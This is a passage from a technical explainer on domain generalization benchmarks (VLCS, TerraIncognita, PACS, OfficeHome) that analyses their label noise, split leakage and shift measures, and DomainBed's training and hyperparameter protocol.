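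The class mix also shifts between domains. Chairs make up nearly a third of SUN09 and about 3% of LabelMe. PASCAL VOC contains three quarters of all the dog images, so when it is the target, the three source domains have only 141 dog images in total, compared with 420 in the target. Some of VOC's difficulty probably comes from this shortage of training examples. Birds and dogs are rare in LabelMe and SUN09. A model that misclassified all of them would lose less than five points of accuracy on LabelMe and less than two on SUN09. Accuracy on those domains therefore mostly measures whether the model can tell people, cars and (in SUN09) chairs apart.

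Caltech101 is nearly solved as a target. All fourteen methods in DomainBed score between 97.1% and 99.0% on it, and ERM misclassifies about 26 of the roughly 1,130 test images. LabelMe is the hardest domain, with scores from 62.5% to 66.1%, and accounts for 40% of ERM's error across the four domains. As with photos in PACS, differences on Caltech101 change the VLCS average too little to mean much, so a real gain has to come from the other three domains.

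Long, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Target and Contribution Scheduling for Domain Generalization*, say that VLCS is challenging because its images are scene-centred. That fits LabelMe and SUN09, the two targets with the lowest scores, but not Caltech101, which is object-centred. An average over VLCS mixes this one trivial target with three harder ones.

### Poorly matched labels

A second problem is that VLCS gives each image a single label, even when the scene contains several objects. A photo of a street may contain people, parked cars and a café chair. If the label is "person", a model that answers "car" or "chair" gets the image wrong, even though those objects are in the photo.

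Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, ran into this when they cleaned the DomainBed datasets. They used a pretrained image-text model, which turns images and captions into vectors so that an image and a fitting caption end up close together. For an image I with label c they compared the image's vector f_I(I) with the vector f_T(T_c) of a caption such as "A photo of a dog":

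$$s(I,c)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T_c)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T_c)\|}$$

A low score means the model matches the picture only weakly to its label. That could be because the label is wrong, or because the object is small, unusual or one of many. To find out how often the label was wrong, Teterwak and colleagues divided the scores below 0.2 into four intervals and checked 100 random images per interval from each dataset. They then discarded every image that scored below 0.15. The table lists the share of wrong labels in each interval and the share of each dataset that they discarded.

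| Dataset | Score below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.20 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 33% | 14% | 9% | 3% | 12.41% |
| PACS | none listed | 46% | 5% | 0% | 3.05% |
| OfficeHome | 100% | 45% | 28% | 12% | 0.92% |
| TerraIncognita | none listed | 55% | 34% | 23% | 0.22% |

Teterwak and colleagues list 12.41% of VLCS, about 1,330 images, under the heading of mislabelled images. When they checked a sample, two thirds of the VLCS labels were correct even in the lowest score interval, so 12.41% is not the dataset's error rate. If all the discarded images scored between 0.10 and 0.15, where 9% of labels were wrong, they would include about 120 errors, or 1.1% of the dataset. If all scored below 0.05, they would include about 440 errors, or 4.1%. The actual number is between these two, probably nearer the lower one, since extremely low scores should be rarer than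 moderately low ones.

That range doesn't include errors among the images they kept. The check found errors in 3% of the images just above the cutoff and didn't cover those higher up. The range is also based on samples of 100, and 9 errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%.

Teterwak and colleagues also trained a model on 80% of the images from all four domains and tested it on the remaining 20%. It scored 93.8% on the well-matched images they kept, 92.4% on the less well matched images they kept, and 87.9% on VLCS as a whole. Because the whole includes the discarded images, the model's predictions must have matched the labels on only about half of those. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over domains. In the human check, far more than half of these labels were correct, so in many cases where the prediction and label differed, the label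 is presumably right and the model predicted something more prominent in the picture.

Other evidence in the paper fits this explanation. In all the datasets except TerraIncognita, the score tends to rise with the size of the labelled object in the image. Teterwak and colleagues also used an automated tool to describe how the less well matched images in each class differ from the rest. The tool identified historical architecture as the difference for SUN09 cars, and people walking on city streets for LabelMe chairs. A photograph of old buildings can contain a car that is not its main subject.

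The highest achievable accuracy on VLCS is below 100%, and probably well below it for LabelMe and SUN09. Removing the discarded images would raise scores but also remove many cluttered scenes that make those domains hard. Results on a cleaned VLCS are therefore not comparable with results on the standard version.

The pattern is reversed for TerraIncognita. Teterwak and colleagues discarded only 0.22% of it, about 50 images, but almost a quarter of the labels they checked just above the cutoff were wrong. Some of these labels may be correct, because when a frame is too dark or blurred to identify, biologists label it from other frames taken at the same moment, which someone judging a single frame can't do.

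### Known and new camera locations

VLCS can't separate the effect of a new photographer from that of a new place or a different subject. Beery and colleagues wanted a cleaner experiment, so they used camera traps, which trigger automatically and stay in one place. No photographer chooses the framing, and all the images from one location share a background. They picked 20 locations at random from 140 in the American Southwest, staying within one region so that the plants and animals would be much the same at every location.

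The pictures are difficult even for people. Beery and colleagues list poor lighting, motion blur, small or distant animals, animals behind bushes or rocks, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of them is visible. At night, some cameras use infrared and others use a white flash.

Beery and colleagues divided the 57,868 images by location and date. Nine randomly chosen locations supplied 23,275 test images for new locations, and one more supplied 1,725 validation images. At the other ten, images from odd-numbered days formed the test set for known locations (15,827 images), and images from even-numbered days went into training (13,553) and validation (3,484). The paper gives the validation share as 5% of the even-day images, but the counts make it about 20%. They alternated days because a single cutoff date would have added a change of season, with different vegetation and animals.

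"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, once on whole images and once on animals cropped out with hand-drawn boxes. Because the cameras take short bursts of frames, the paper also scored whole bursts, once by the network's most confident prediction and once by whether it got any frame right. The error rates in the table exclude empty frames.

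| Input | Scoring | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | each frame | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Whole image | most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Whole image | any frame right | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% |
| Cropped animal | each frame | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped animal | most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |
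| Cropped animal | any frame right | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the error by more than half at both known and new locations. The gap between them shrinks from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error at new locations is now 2.4 times the error at known ones, up from 2.15 times. The gap in points is more useful for estimating the work of correcting mistakes by hand, and by that measure cropping halves the extra work at a new site. The ratio shows that the network clearly still depends on location. Cropped images still differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and they include some background inside the box.

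Cropping also changes more than the background. The network takes images of a fixed size, so an animal that might have been a small patch fills the frame once cropped, and some of the improvement must come from that magnification.

Detecting animals transferred to new locations much better than identifying their species. Beery and colleagues trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and their score fell only from about 77 at familiar locations to about 71 at new ones. When the detectors could use the best frame of a burst, they scored about 85 at both familiar and new locations. This suggests that the difficulty with whole images comes more from telling species apart against an unfamiliar background than from noticing that an animal is there.

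Adding photographs from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. Accuracy on cropped animals there was 80.6% with a quarter of each location's training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a class needs about 500 training examples to reach a given error at known locations and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. In Torralba and Efros's terms, a training image is then worth a twentieth as much at a new location. The estimate comes from straight lines fitted to very scattered points (the average r² is 0.26), so the factor of 20 is only rough.

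The two columns of the table probably come from slightly different versions of the network. In each training run, Beery and colleagues saved two checkpoints, one that did best on validation images from known locations and one that did best at the extra new location. The figures for new locations therefore benefited somewhat from a location outside the training set, though not from the nine that supplied the test images.

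### The four locations in DomainBed

The ten classes in DomainBed's version are bird, bobcat, cat, coyote, dog, opossum, rabbit, raccoon, squirrel and empty. Including empty frames barely changed Beery and colleagues' whole-image errors, which were 20.83% and 41.08% with those frames.

The table lists the number of images at each location and ERM's accuracy when that location is the target. The standard errors come from three repetitions.

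| Target location | Images | ERM accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L38 | 9,736 | 42.1% | 1.4 |
| L43 | 3,970 | 56.9% | 1.8 |
| L46 | 5,883 | 35.7% | 3.9 |
| L100 | 4,741 | 49.8% | 4.4 |

L43 looks like the easiest location and L46 like the hardest, but the evidence for L43 is stronger. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the ERM experiment with two other ways of choosing hyperparameters, and L43 scored highest both times. L100 scored 34.4% in one of them, below L46, and 59.4% in the other, nearly as high as L43. One high score on L100 is therefore not enough to show that a method "solves" it.

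The average of 46.1% is well below the 59% accuracy that Beery and colleagues got at new locations. DomainBed trains on three locations instead of ten, but this may not explain the gap, because Beery and colleagues found that accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was stable once they trained on more than two. DomainBed also shrinks images to 224 pixels on a side, compared with 299 for Inception-v3, so small animals lose detail.

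A more likely cause is the mix of species. A few species supply most of the images at each of the twenty locations, and Beery and colleagues describe each location's mix as "different and peculiar". They nevertheless argued that the mix probably didn't explain the gap they found between known and new locations, because the two sets of test images had similar proportions of each species overall. That argument relies on averaging over nine or ten locations. DomainBed tests on one location at a time, so differences in the species mix don't average out.

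The mix of animals at a location can change a classifier's accuracy substantially, even if the classifier recognises each species as well there as elsewhere. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of raccoons and 40% of bobcats at every location. It scores 80% at a location with four raccoons for every bobcat, and 50% at a location with the opposite mix. It is therefore worth counting the images in each of a location's class folders before drawing conclusions from a low score there.

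Real camera-trap projects face the same combination of changes. WILDS, a set of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice, lists illumination, camera angle, background, vegetation, colour and animal frequencies as differing between cameras. Its camera-trap task has 182 species, so a result on TerraIncognita's ten classes covers only a small part of the problem.

### How many images TerraIncognita has

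Papers give different sizes for TerraIncognita. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 24,788 images, and most later papers repeat that number. Long and colleagues report 24,330 for the same four locations and ten classes, without explaining the difference. Their dataset descriptions aren't always reliable, since they list 5 categories for OfficeHome instead of 65. But the four location folders in the table above add up to exactly 24,330, so their count appears to be correct for the files people train on.

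The counts of 24,788 and 24,330 differ by 458, or just under 2%. The larger may be the number of labelled animals and the smaller the number of images, because Beery and colleagues annotated each animal in a frame separately, but this is a guess. The difference is too small to affect a comparison of scores, and finding 24,330 files after downloading the data doesn't necessarily mean that the download failed.

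Image counts also differ for the full collection from which Beery and colleagues drew their twenty locations. They report 243,187 images from 140 locations, while the Labeled Information Library of Alexandria (LILA), which now hosts the data, lists 243,100, about 70% of them empty.

The number of classes is the quickest way to tell whether a paper used the original 2018 dataset (15 or 16 classes) or DomainBed's subset (10).

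### Bursts that cross the split

When a camera trap detects movement, it takes a burst of pictures, about one per second. In Beery and colleagues' data, a burst has one to five frames. Consecutive frames can be nearly identical, with the same animal in the same pose against the same bushes.

Beery and colleagues made sure that no burst had frames in both the training and the validation set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a simpler procedure for DomainBed. They pool all the images of a dataset, and for each repetition they shuffle the images of each domain and split them 80/20. In a source domain, the larger part is used for training and the smaller for validation. They describe no step that keeps bursts together.

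If the split works as they describe, it separates most bursts. Take a validation image from a burst of k frames. Each of the other frames has a 20% chance of landing in the validation part too, so the probability that at least one of them is in the training part is

$$1-0.2^{\,k-1}$$

The chance that a validation image has a close copy in the training data is 80% for a burst of two frames, 96% for three and 99.8% for five. Most validation images from bursts of more than one frame therefore have a close copy in the training data.

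This leakage is an inference from the published description, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not measure it. Two checks would settle the question for a particular copy of the code. The first is to read the function that splits each domain and see whether it uses anything other than a random shuffle. The second is to count the validation images that share a sequence with a training image, which a short script can do because the annotation file for the original data records a sequence number for every image.

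The leak inflates accuracy on the source locations, which training-domain validation uses to choose a model. It doesn't directly inflate the published scores, because a target location's images never enter training. It can also inflate any in-distribution accuracy reported on TerraIncognita. Teterwak and colleagues' model trained on all the domains scored 92.4%, while Beery and colleagues' classifier scored about 81% at known locations on images from different days. Teterwak and colleagues used a much stronger backbone and fewer classes, which could explain the whole difference. But if they also split the images at random, some of those 11 points come from near-copies, and the gap between known and new locations looks larger than it is.

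Bursts also affect the test images, though less severely. A model tends to classify five frames of one raccoon either all correctly or all incorrectly, so 4,000 test images provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent images would.

Shuffling bursts instead of images keeps all frames with the same sequence number on the same side of the train/validation split. This prevents the closest copies from appearing in both sets, though the same animal may still walk past again ten minutes later and appear in the other set. Splitting by day, as Beery and colleagues did for their test set at known locations, is stricter. Either change would make validation accuracy differ from that of an unmodified DomainBed run, so it should be reported.

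## Measuring which kind of shift a benchmark contains

Words such as "style" and "background" describe the differences a person notices between two domains, but they don't specify whether a cue that helped in training disappears in the target domain or becomes associated with the wrong class. Several groups have tried to measure this, and their results limit what we can conclude from scores on the four datasets.

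### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates the features that determine an image's label, such as the shape of an animal, from those that don't, such as the background. It measures two kinds of shift in the second group. Diversity shift adds up the differences between the training and test distributions over the feature values that occur in only one of them. Correlation shift measures how much the link between these features and the label changes between training and test data, over the values that occur in both.

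$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either distribution.

Cows on grass and camels on sand, an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, show how the formulas work. Suppose the background is the only feature that can mislead, with these invented frequencies:

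| Background | Share of training images | Share of test images | Cows among training images | Cows among test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 50% | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| sand | 50% | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| snow | 0% | 20% | none | 50% |

Only snow belongs to S, so diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. Grass contributes √(0.5 × 0.4) × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.54 to the correlation integral, and sand contributes the same. Correlation shift is half their sum, 0.54, so it is much larger than diversity shift. If every test image showed snow instead, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift 0, however strongly cows and grass were correlated in the training data.

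The formulas imply that diversity shift and correlation shift can't add up to more than 1. Correlation shift needs backgrounds that occur on both sides, and a large diversity shift leaves few of those.

Nobody has a list of the misleading features in a photograph, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to find them. The network learned to predict an image's domain from the image and its label, much like Torralba and Efros's classifier for photo collections. The features that help it do this are the ones that differ between domains. Ye and colleagues then estimated how densely each domain's images fill the space of those features. Regions that only one domain fills count towards diversity shift, and label differences in regions that both fill count towards correlation shift. The table gives their averages over five runs. The last column is one minus the diversity shift, which is the largest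 correlation shift possible given that diversity shift.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Largest possible correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 1.00 |

Ye and colleagues name VLCS as a dataset with diversity shift but didn't measure it.

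OfficeHome's score of zero is decent evidence that few cues change their meaning between its styles, because the score could have been much higher. TerraIncognita's zero is almost no evidence about whether backgrounds mislead a classifier there, because its score could not have exceeded 0.08.

OfficeHome's low diversity shift is surprising, since a person can easily tell its clip art from its photos. The low value may come from the overlap between the two photographic domains and from the mixture of styles in the art domain. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift doesn't measure how difficult a dataset is.

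Ye and colleagues sampled every class equally often, which removes differences in class frequency. TerraIncognita's 0.92 therefore also excludes the changing mix of species, a likely reason for low scores on that dataset.

All these estimates are rough. Individual runs on PACS with the same network gave diversity shifts from 0.56 to 0.97, and one run with a different network gave 2.68, although diversity shift can't exceed 1 by definition.

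Ye and colleagues then asked whether the kind of shift predicts which training methods work. They compared 15 methods with ERM on four datasets with mostly diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and a set of tissue slides from several hospitals) and three with mostly correlation shift (Colored MNIST, a set of celebrity photos and a set of animals and vehicles in different surroundings). A method gained a point for each dataset where it scored above ERM's error bar and lost one for each where it scored below. Three methods had a positive total on the diversity group and two on the correlation group, but no method had a positive total on both.

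The evidence that different shifts need different methods is weaker than it looks. ERM's error bar on PACS was 0.0, so a method that scored 81.6% earned a full point for beating ERM's 81.5%. The two methods that led on the correlation group did so only because of their results on Colored MNIST. The finding that no method consistently beat ERM is much better supported.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

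Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, split the shift differently. Covariate shift is a change in which images occur, P(X), and concept shift is a change in how images map to labels, P(Y|X). They measure covariate shift by how much the average disagreement between two classifiers can differ between the training and test domains, taking the pair of classifiers for which this difference is largest. If any classifier is allowed and the loss runs from 0 to 1, this simplifies to

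$$M_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{2}\int|p_{\text{tr}}(x)-p_{\text{te}}(x)|\,dx$$

Concept shift is measured by how often the labelling rules of two domains disagree on the same images. If the rules disagree on 5% of the training images and 15% of the test images, the smaller version of the measure is 0.05 and the larger is 0.15. OfficeHome would have some concept shift if one domain labelled laptops "laptop" and another labelled them "computer".

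In the cow and camel example, concept shift is zero, because a cow on sand is still a cow. Covariate shift is 0.66 if only the animal and background vary. This figure combines the new snow scenes with the swapped backgrounds, so it doesn't distinguish unfamiliar cues from misleading ones. The terminology is also unsettled. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, yet diversity shift in this example is only 0.10.

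Zhang and colleagues proved bounds suggesting that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. They measured both shifts in existing datasets and in their own, which has 80 categories of photographs in shared settings such as grass and water, and concluded that theirs was the better test. They designed both the measures and the dataset they favoured, so their ranking deserves some caution. Their warning about concept shift is useful for OfficeHome and VLCS, where some labels are ambiguous, because no training method can learn a labelling rule that appears only in the target domain.

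### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that on several benchmarks, models' out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with their in-distribution accuracy, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes this pattern as useful for choosing models, since the model with higher in-distribution accuracy will probably have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too.

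The line is straight only after a probit transform Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% accuracy into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The pattern holds if there is a slope a and a small error ε such that, for every model f,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\varepsilon$$

With a slope of 2 and no error, a model with 97.7% accuracy in distribution gets 84.1% out of distribution, and a model with 84.1% in distribution gets 69.1% out of distribution.

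Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, see this pattern as a warning sign. A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as grass in pictures of cows. Relying on such a cue should raise a model's accuracy in distribution and lower it out of distribution. If out-of-distribution accuracy instead consistently rises with in-distribution accuracy, the test data contain no shift under which relying on the cue lowers accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for testing resistance to spurious correlations.

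They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. In a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Sanmi Koyejo had explained that for this to happen, the spurious correlation must reverse out of distribution, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

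A benchmark can still favor a classifier that relies on background if the link between background and animal weakens only slightly in the test domain. Suppose one classifier judges animals by shape and is right 80% of the time in every domain, while another judges only by background and is right 90% of the time on the training domains. If the background still matches the animal in 85% of the test images, the background classifier ranks first. It ranks below the shape classifier only when the match falls below 80%.

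In their audit, most leading datasets showed accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers three of the four datasets here, each with the target domain on which DomainBed's ERM scored lowest. Across thousands of models, the correlation between the two transformed accuracies was 0.81 for PACS (sketches), 0.95 for VLCS (LabelMe) and 0.89 for TerraIncognita (location L46). By the misspecification argument, all three fail as tests of resistance to spurious correlations. The experiment did not include OfficeHome. Its correlation shift of zero suggests that it fails too, but this is an inference.

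The high correlations may partly reflect which models went into them. Salaudeen and colleagues trained models ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, some from scratch and some pretrained. Weak networks do badly both in and out of distribution, so including a few can produce a high linear correlation even if the pattern among the other models is loose. Rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the models' accuracies are, was only 0.67 for PACS, 0.61 for VLCS and 0.60 for TerraIncognita. Among the good models, in-distribution accuracy is probably a much poorer guide to out-of-distribution accuracy than you would expect from a correlation of 0.95.

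### Images on which better models do worse

The same experiment was designed to find out whether the line hides failures. Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, looks for test images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It has four steps:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the source domains and record each model's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record, for every model and every target image, whether the model classified the image correctly.
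3. Fix a subset size N and search for the N target images that make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
4. Compute the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and minimizes

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big)+\lambda\Big(N-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

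The second term pushes the weights to add up to N. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among the results and 20% for the final correlation. Using separate models for the final correlation is important because a search over thousands of images could find a subset that suits only the models it started from.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also gives the correlations for two subsets of the same size, one of random images and one of the images that models misclassified most often.

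| Dataset (target) | Models | All target images | Subset size | Selected | Random | Most misclassified | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketch) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| VLCS (LabelMe) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| TerraIncognita (L46) | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |

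The −0.30 correlation for PACS is weak evidence. The subset is tiny, and its rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produced the negative value. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the subset may be too small to be informative. But in the same experiment on chest X-rays, a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the target data, had a correlation of −0.46.

TerraIncognita shows the clearest reversal of the three. The correlation was −0.77 with 1,000 selected images, compared with −0.24 for the 1,000 most misclassified. The selected images include bobcats behind obstacles and infrared shots, while the images left out look more like the training data, with centred bobcats in daylight. This fits the idea that models trained on clear daytime pictures learn cues that fail at night.

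VLCS gives each crowded scene a single label, which could explain part of the effect, because a better model may be more likely to name the most prominent object and be marked wrong. The most misclassified LabelMe images also had a negative correlation, not far from that of the selected images. But when Salaudeen and colleagues tested image-text models with no training on the benchmark, the better models also did better on the selected images, with a correlation of at least 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS and 0.84 on TerraIncognita. If most of the selected labels were wrong, the better image-text models should have done worse on those images too.

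Noisy training labels can also disrupt the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In experiments on Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more. On a noisy dataset, the correlation stayed positive when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. A negative correlation alone therefore cannot identify a spurious background or texture.

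It is hard to find out what the selected images have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe how these images differ from the rest, but found the approach inconsistent. For PACS, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions", which makes little sense for pencil sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues released the subsets, so anyone can report accuracy on the L46 images next to the ordinary score without training thousands of models.

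### Trade-offs that an experiment can miss

OODSelect changes which images are counted. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) instead kept the test set fixed and changed which models they compared. A large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported no case in which models that were more accurate in distribution did worse out of distribution, but Teney and colleagues found such cases in the tissue-slide dataset Camelyon17 and in four of five other datasets.

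For Camelyon17, they took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. They retrained each network's last layer for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data) with ten seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. When they plotted only the ten-epoch classifiers from all ten networks together, this trade-off disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different out-of-distribution accuracy, as in Wenzel's study.

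They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that made each rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and made the trade-off obvious. They argue that comparing many architectures is no substitute for this method, because different architectures often learn similar shortcuts.

A positive line is therefore evidence about the models in the plot, and weaker evidence about the dataset. This somewhat weakens the case for misspecification, since a benchmark that shows no trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across thousands of assorted networks may still contain one within a single training run. In such cases, the common practice of choosing models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the models that do best out of distribution.

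### Claims each dataset can support

Results on **PACS** can support a claim that a method copes when familiar cues are missing. Its diversity shift is large, and the gains from restyled training images suggest that it can detect reliance on texture and colour, even though it shows accuracy on the line. The results can't show that a method resists cues that point to the wrong class, because the sketches remove a giraffe's coat pattern but don't put that pattern on a horse.

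**OfficeHome** can support a claim that a classifier with many classes works across several overlapping styles. Its diversity shift is 0.17, so it is a poor basis for claims about large shifts, and it is the worst of the four for claims about spurious correlations. An accuracy gain on it may come only from better recognition of household objects.

**VLCS** can support a claim that a method transfers between photo collections with different framing and subject matter. Without a measured diversity or correlation shift, a higher score does not justify saying that the method "removes dataset bias", especially since a correlation of 0.95 means that almost any better network would score higher on LabelMe. Results on the 800 selected images would be more convincing, provided someone first checked their labels.

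TerraIncognita measures accuracy at new camera locations, but it can't show that a classifier ignores the background, because lighting, camera type and species mix also change between locations. A more direct test would be to paste the same cropped animals onto empty frames from different locations and check whether the predictions change.

Gains on the four datasets here don't show that a method can ignore misleading cues. To support that claim, Ye and colleagues recommend also testing on datasets with correlation shift, such as Colored MNIST. Gains on Colored MNIST alone show only that a method can ignore colour, and they may not carry over to photographs. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Colored MNIST and similar datasets have simple spurious signals that change strongly between domains, which suits methods designed to remove them, while the shifts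 in DomainBed's datasets are subtler and involve many features at once.

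## Running the standard test: splits, training and repetitions

A score on any of the four datasets also depends on how the test is run. Most papers start from DomainBed's procedure, which can be illustrated using PACS with sketches as the target domain.

### Splitting the images

Some datasets come with official training and test sets. DomainBed does not use these. It pools all the images and randomly splits each domain 80/20. It trains on the larger part of each source domain and validates on the smaller part. It tests on the larger part of the target domain and uses the smaller part only for oracle selection, which chooses the model using labelled target images.

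| Domain | Role | Images | Large part | Small part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo | source | 1,670 | 1,336 for training | 334 for validation |
| art painting | source | 2,048 | 1,639 for training | 409 for validation |
| cartoon | source | 2,344 | 1,876 for training | 468 for validation |
| sketch | target | 3,929 | 3,144 for testing | 785 for oracle selection |

The network therefore trains on 4,851 images, just under half of the dataset.

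In the copy of DomainBed's scripts included in Zhang and Zhang's code for *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (2022), the random seed for the split depends only on the repetition and the domain. Within one repetition, all hyperparameter settings are therefore compared on the same validation images, and all methods train and test on the same images. The function that makes the split takes a domain's images, a count and a seed, so it is very unlikely that DomainBed keeps TerraIncognita's bursts of near-identical frames together.

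### Training one network

By default, DomainBed starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It adds dropout, which randomly switches off some features during training, just before the new final layer. It then continues training every layer except the batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals, normally using the mean and variance of the current batch. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz froze these layers because batches from different domains have different statistics, which hurts domain generalization methods. The frozen layers keep the statistics they learned from ImageNet.

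DomainBed also applies its default random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images. It then trains the network with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Training usually lasts 5,000 steps. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, used that length for all four datasets, with code built on DomainBed. Their evaluation intervals imply that DomainBed's default is one checkpoint every 300 steps, or about 17 per run. At each checkpoint, the code records accuracy on both parts of all four domains, including the target. The log files therefore already contain every candidate model's test scores, and only the experimenter's discipline keeps them from influencing which model is chosen.

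Training for 5,000 steps with the default of 32 images per source domain per step draws 160,000 images from each domain. That is about 120 passes through the PACS photos and 85 through the PACS cartoons, but about 20 through L38, the largest TerraIncognita location. For DomainNet, it would be about two passes through an average domain.

*ERM++* (2023), which presents a stronger version of ERM, argues that the training times in DomainBed and many other methods lead researchers to evaluate models before they have converged. Two passes over the data are probably too few for DomainNet's 345 classes, and Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on it. They considered 5,000 steps enough for the other datasets, which seems safe for PACS but less so for TerraIncognita. Cho and colleagues also tested their new optimizer with longer training and found that it still beat the established ones. This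 check is sensible because a method that merely learns faster would look better in a short run.

### Searching for hyperparameters

For each target domain, DomainBed trains 20 networks with different hyperparameters. A selection rule then picks one, usually by accuracy on the validation images from the source domains. The table lists the hyperparameters that apply to every method and the smaller grid that Cha and colleagues used.

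| Hyperparameter | DomainBed default | DomainBed random draw | Cha and colleagues' grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 to 0.0003 | 0.00001, 0.00003 or 0.00005 |
| images per source domain in a batch | 32 | 8 to 45 | 32 |
| dropout | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0 | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.000001 or 0.0001 |

DomainBed draws the learning rate, batch size and weight decay on a logarithmic scale, so a learning rate is as likely to fall between 0.00001 and 0.00002 as between 0.0001 and 0.0002. Slightly more than half of the learning rates drawn are above 0.00005, the highest value in Cha and colleagues' grid. If high learning rates work badly, many of DomainBed's 20 attempts will produce poor networks that the selection rule has to reject.

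The batch size also changes how much training a network gets, because the number of steps stays the same. A network trained with 8 images per domain in each batch processes 40,000 images from each source domain, and one trained with 45 processes 225,000.

The paper describes the 20 attempts as a random search, but in Zhang and Zhang's copy of the code, attempt 0 uses the default settings and only the other 19 are random. This helps methods with good defaults.

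The same number of attempts tunes some methods less thoroughly than others. ERM has only the four hyperparameters in the table. DANN, which trains its features so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from, has at least eight more, most of them for the second network, so twenty random attempts cover its options much more thinly. If DANN loses to ERM under this protocol, we know only that it loses with a small search, which is still useful if a large one is impractical.

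### Repetitions and averaging

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits each time. One PACS score comes together as follows:

1. In each repetition, choose one of the 20 networks for each target domain and take its test accuracy.
2. Average the four test accuracies, which gives one PACS figure per repetition.
3. Report the mean of the three figures and its standard error.

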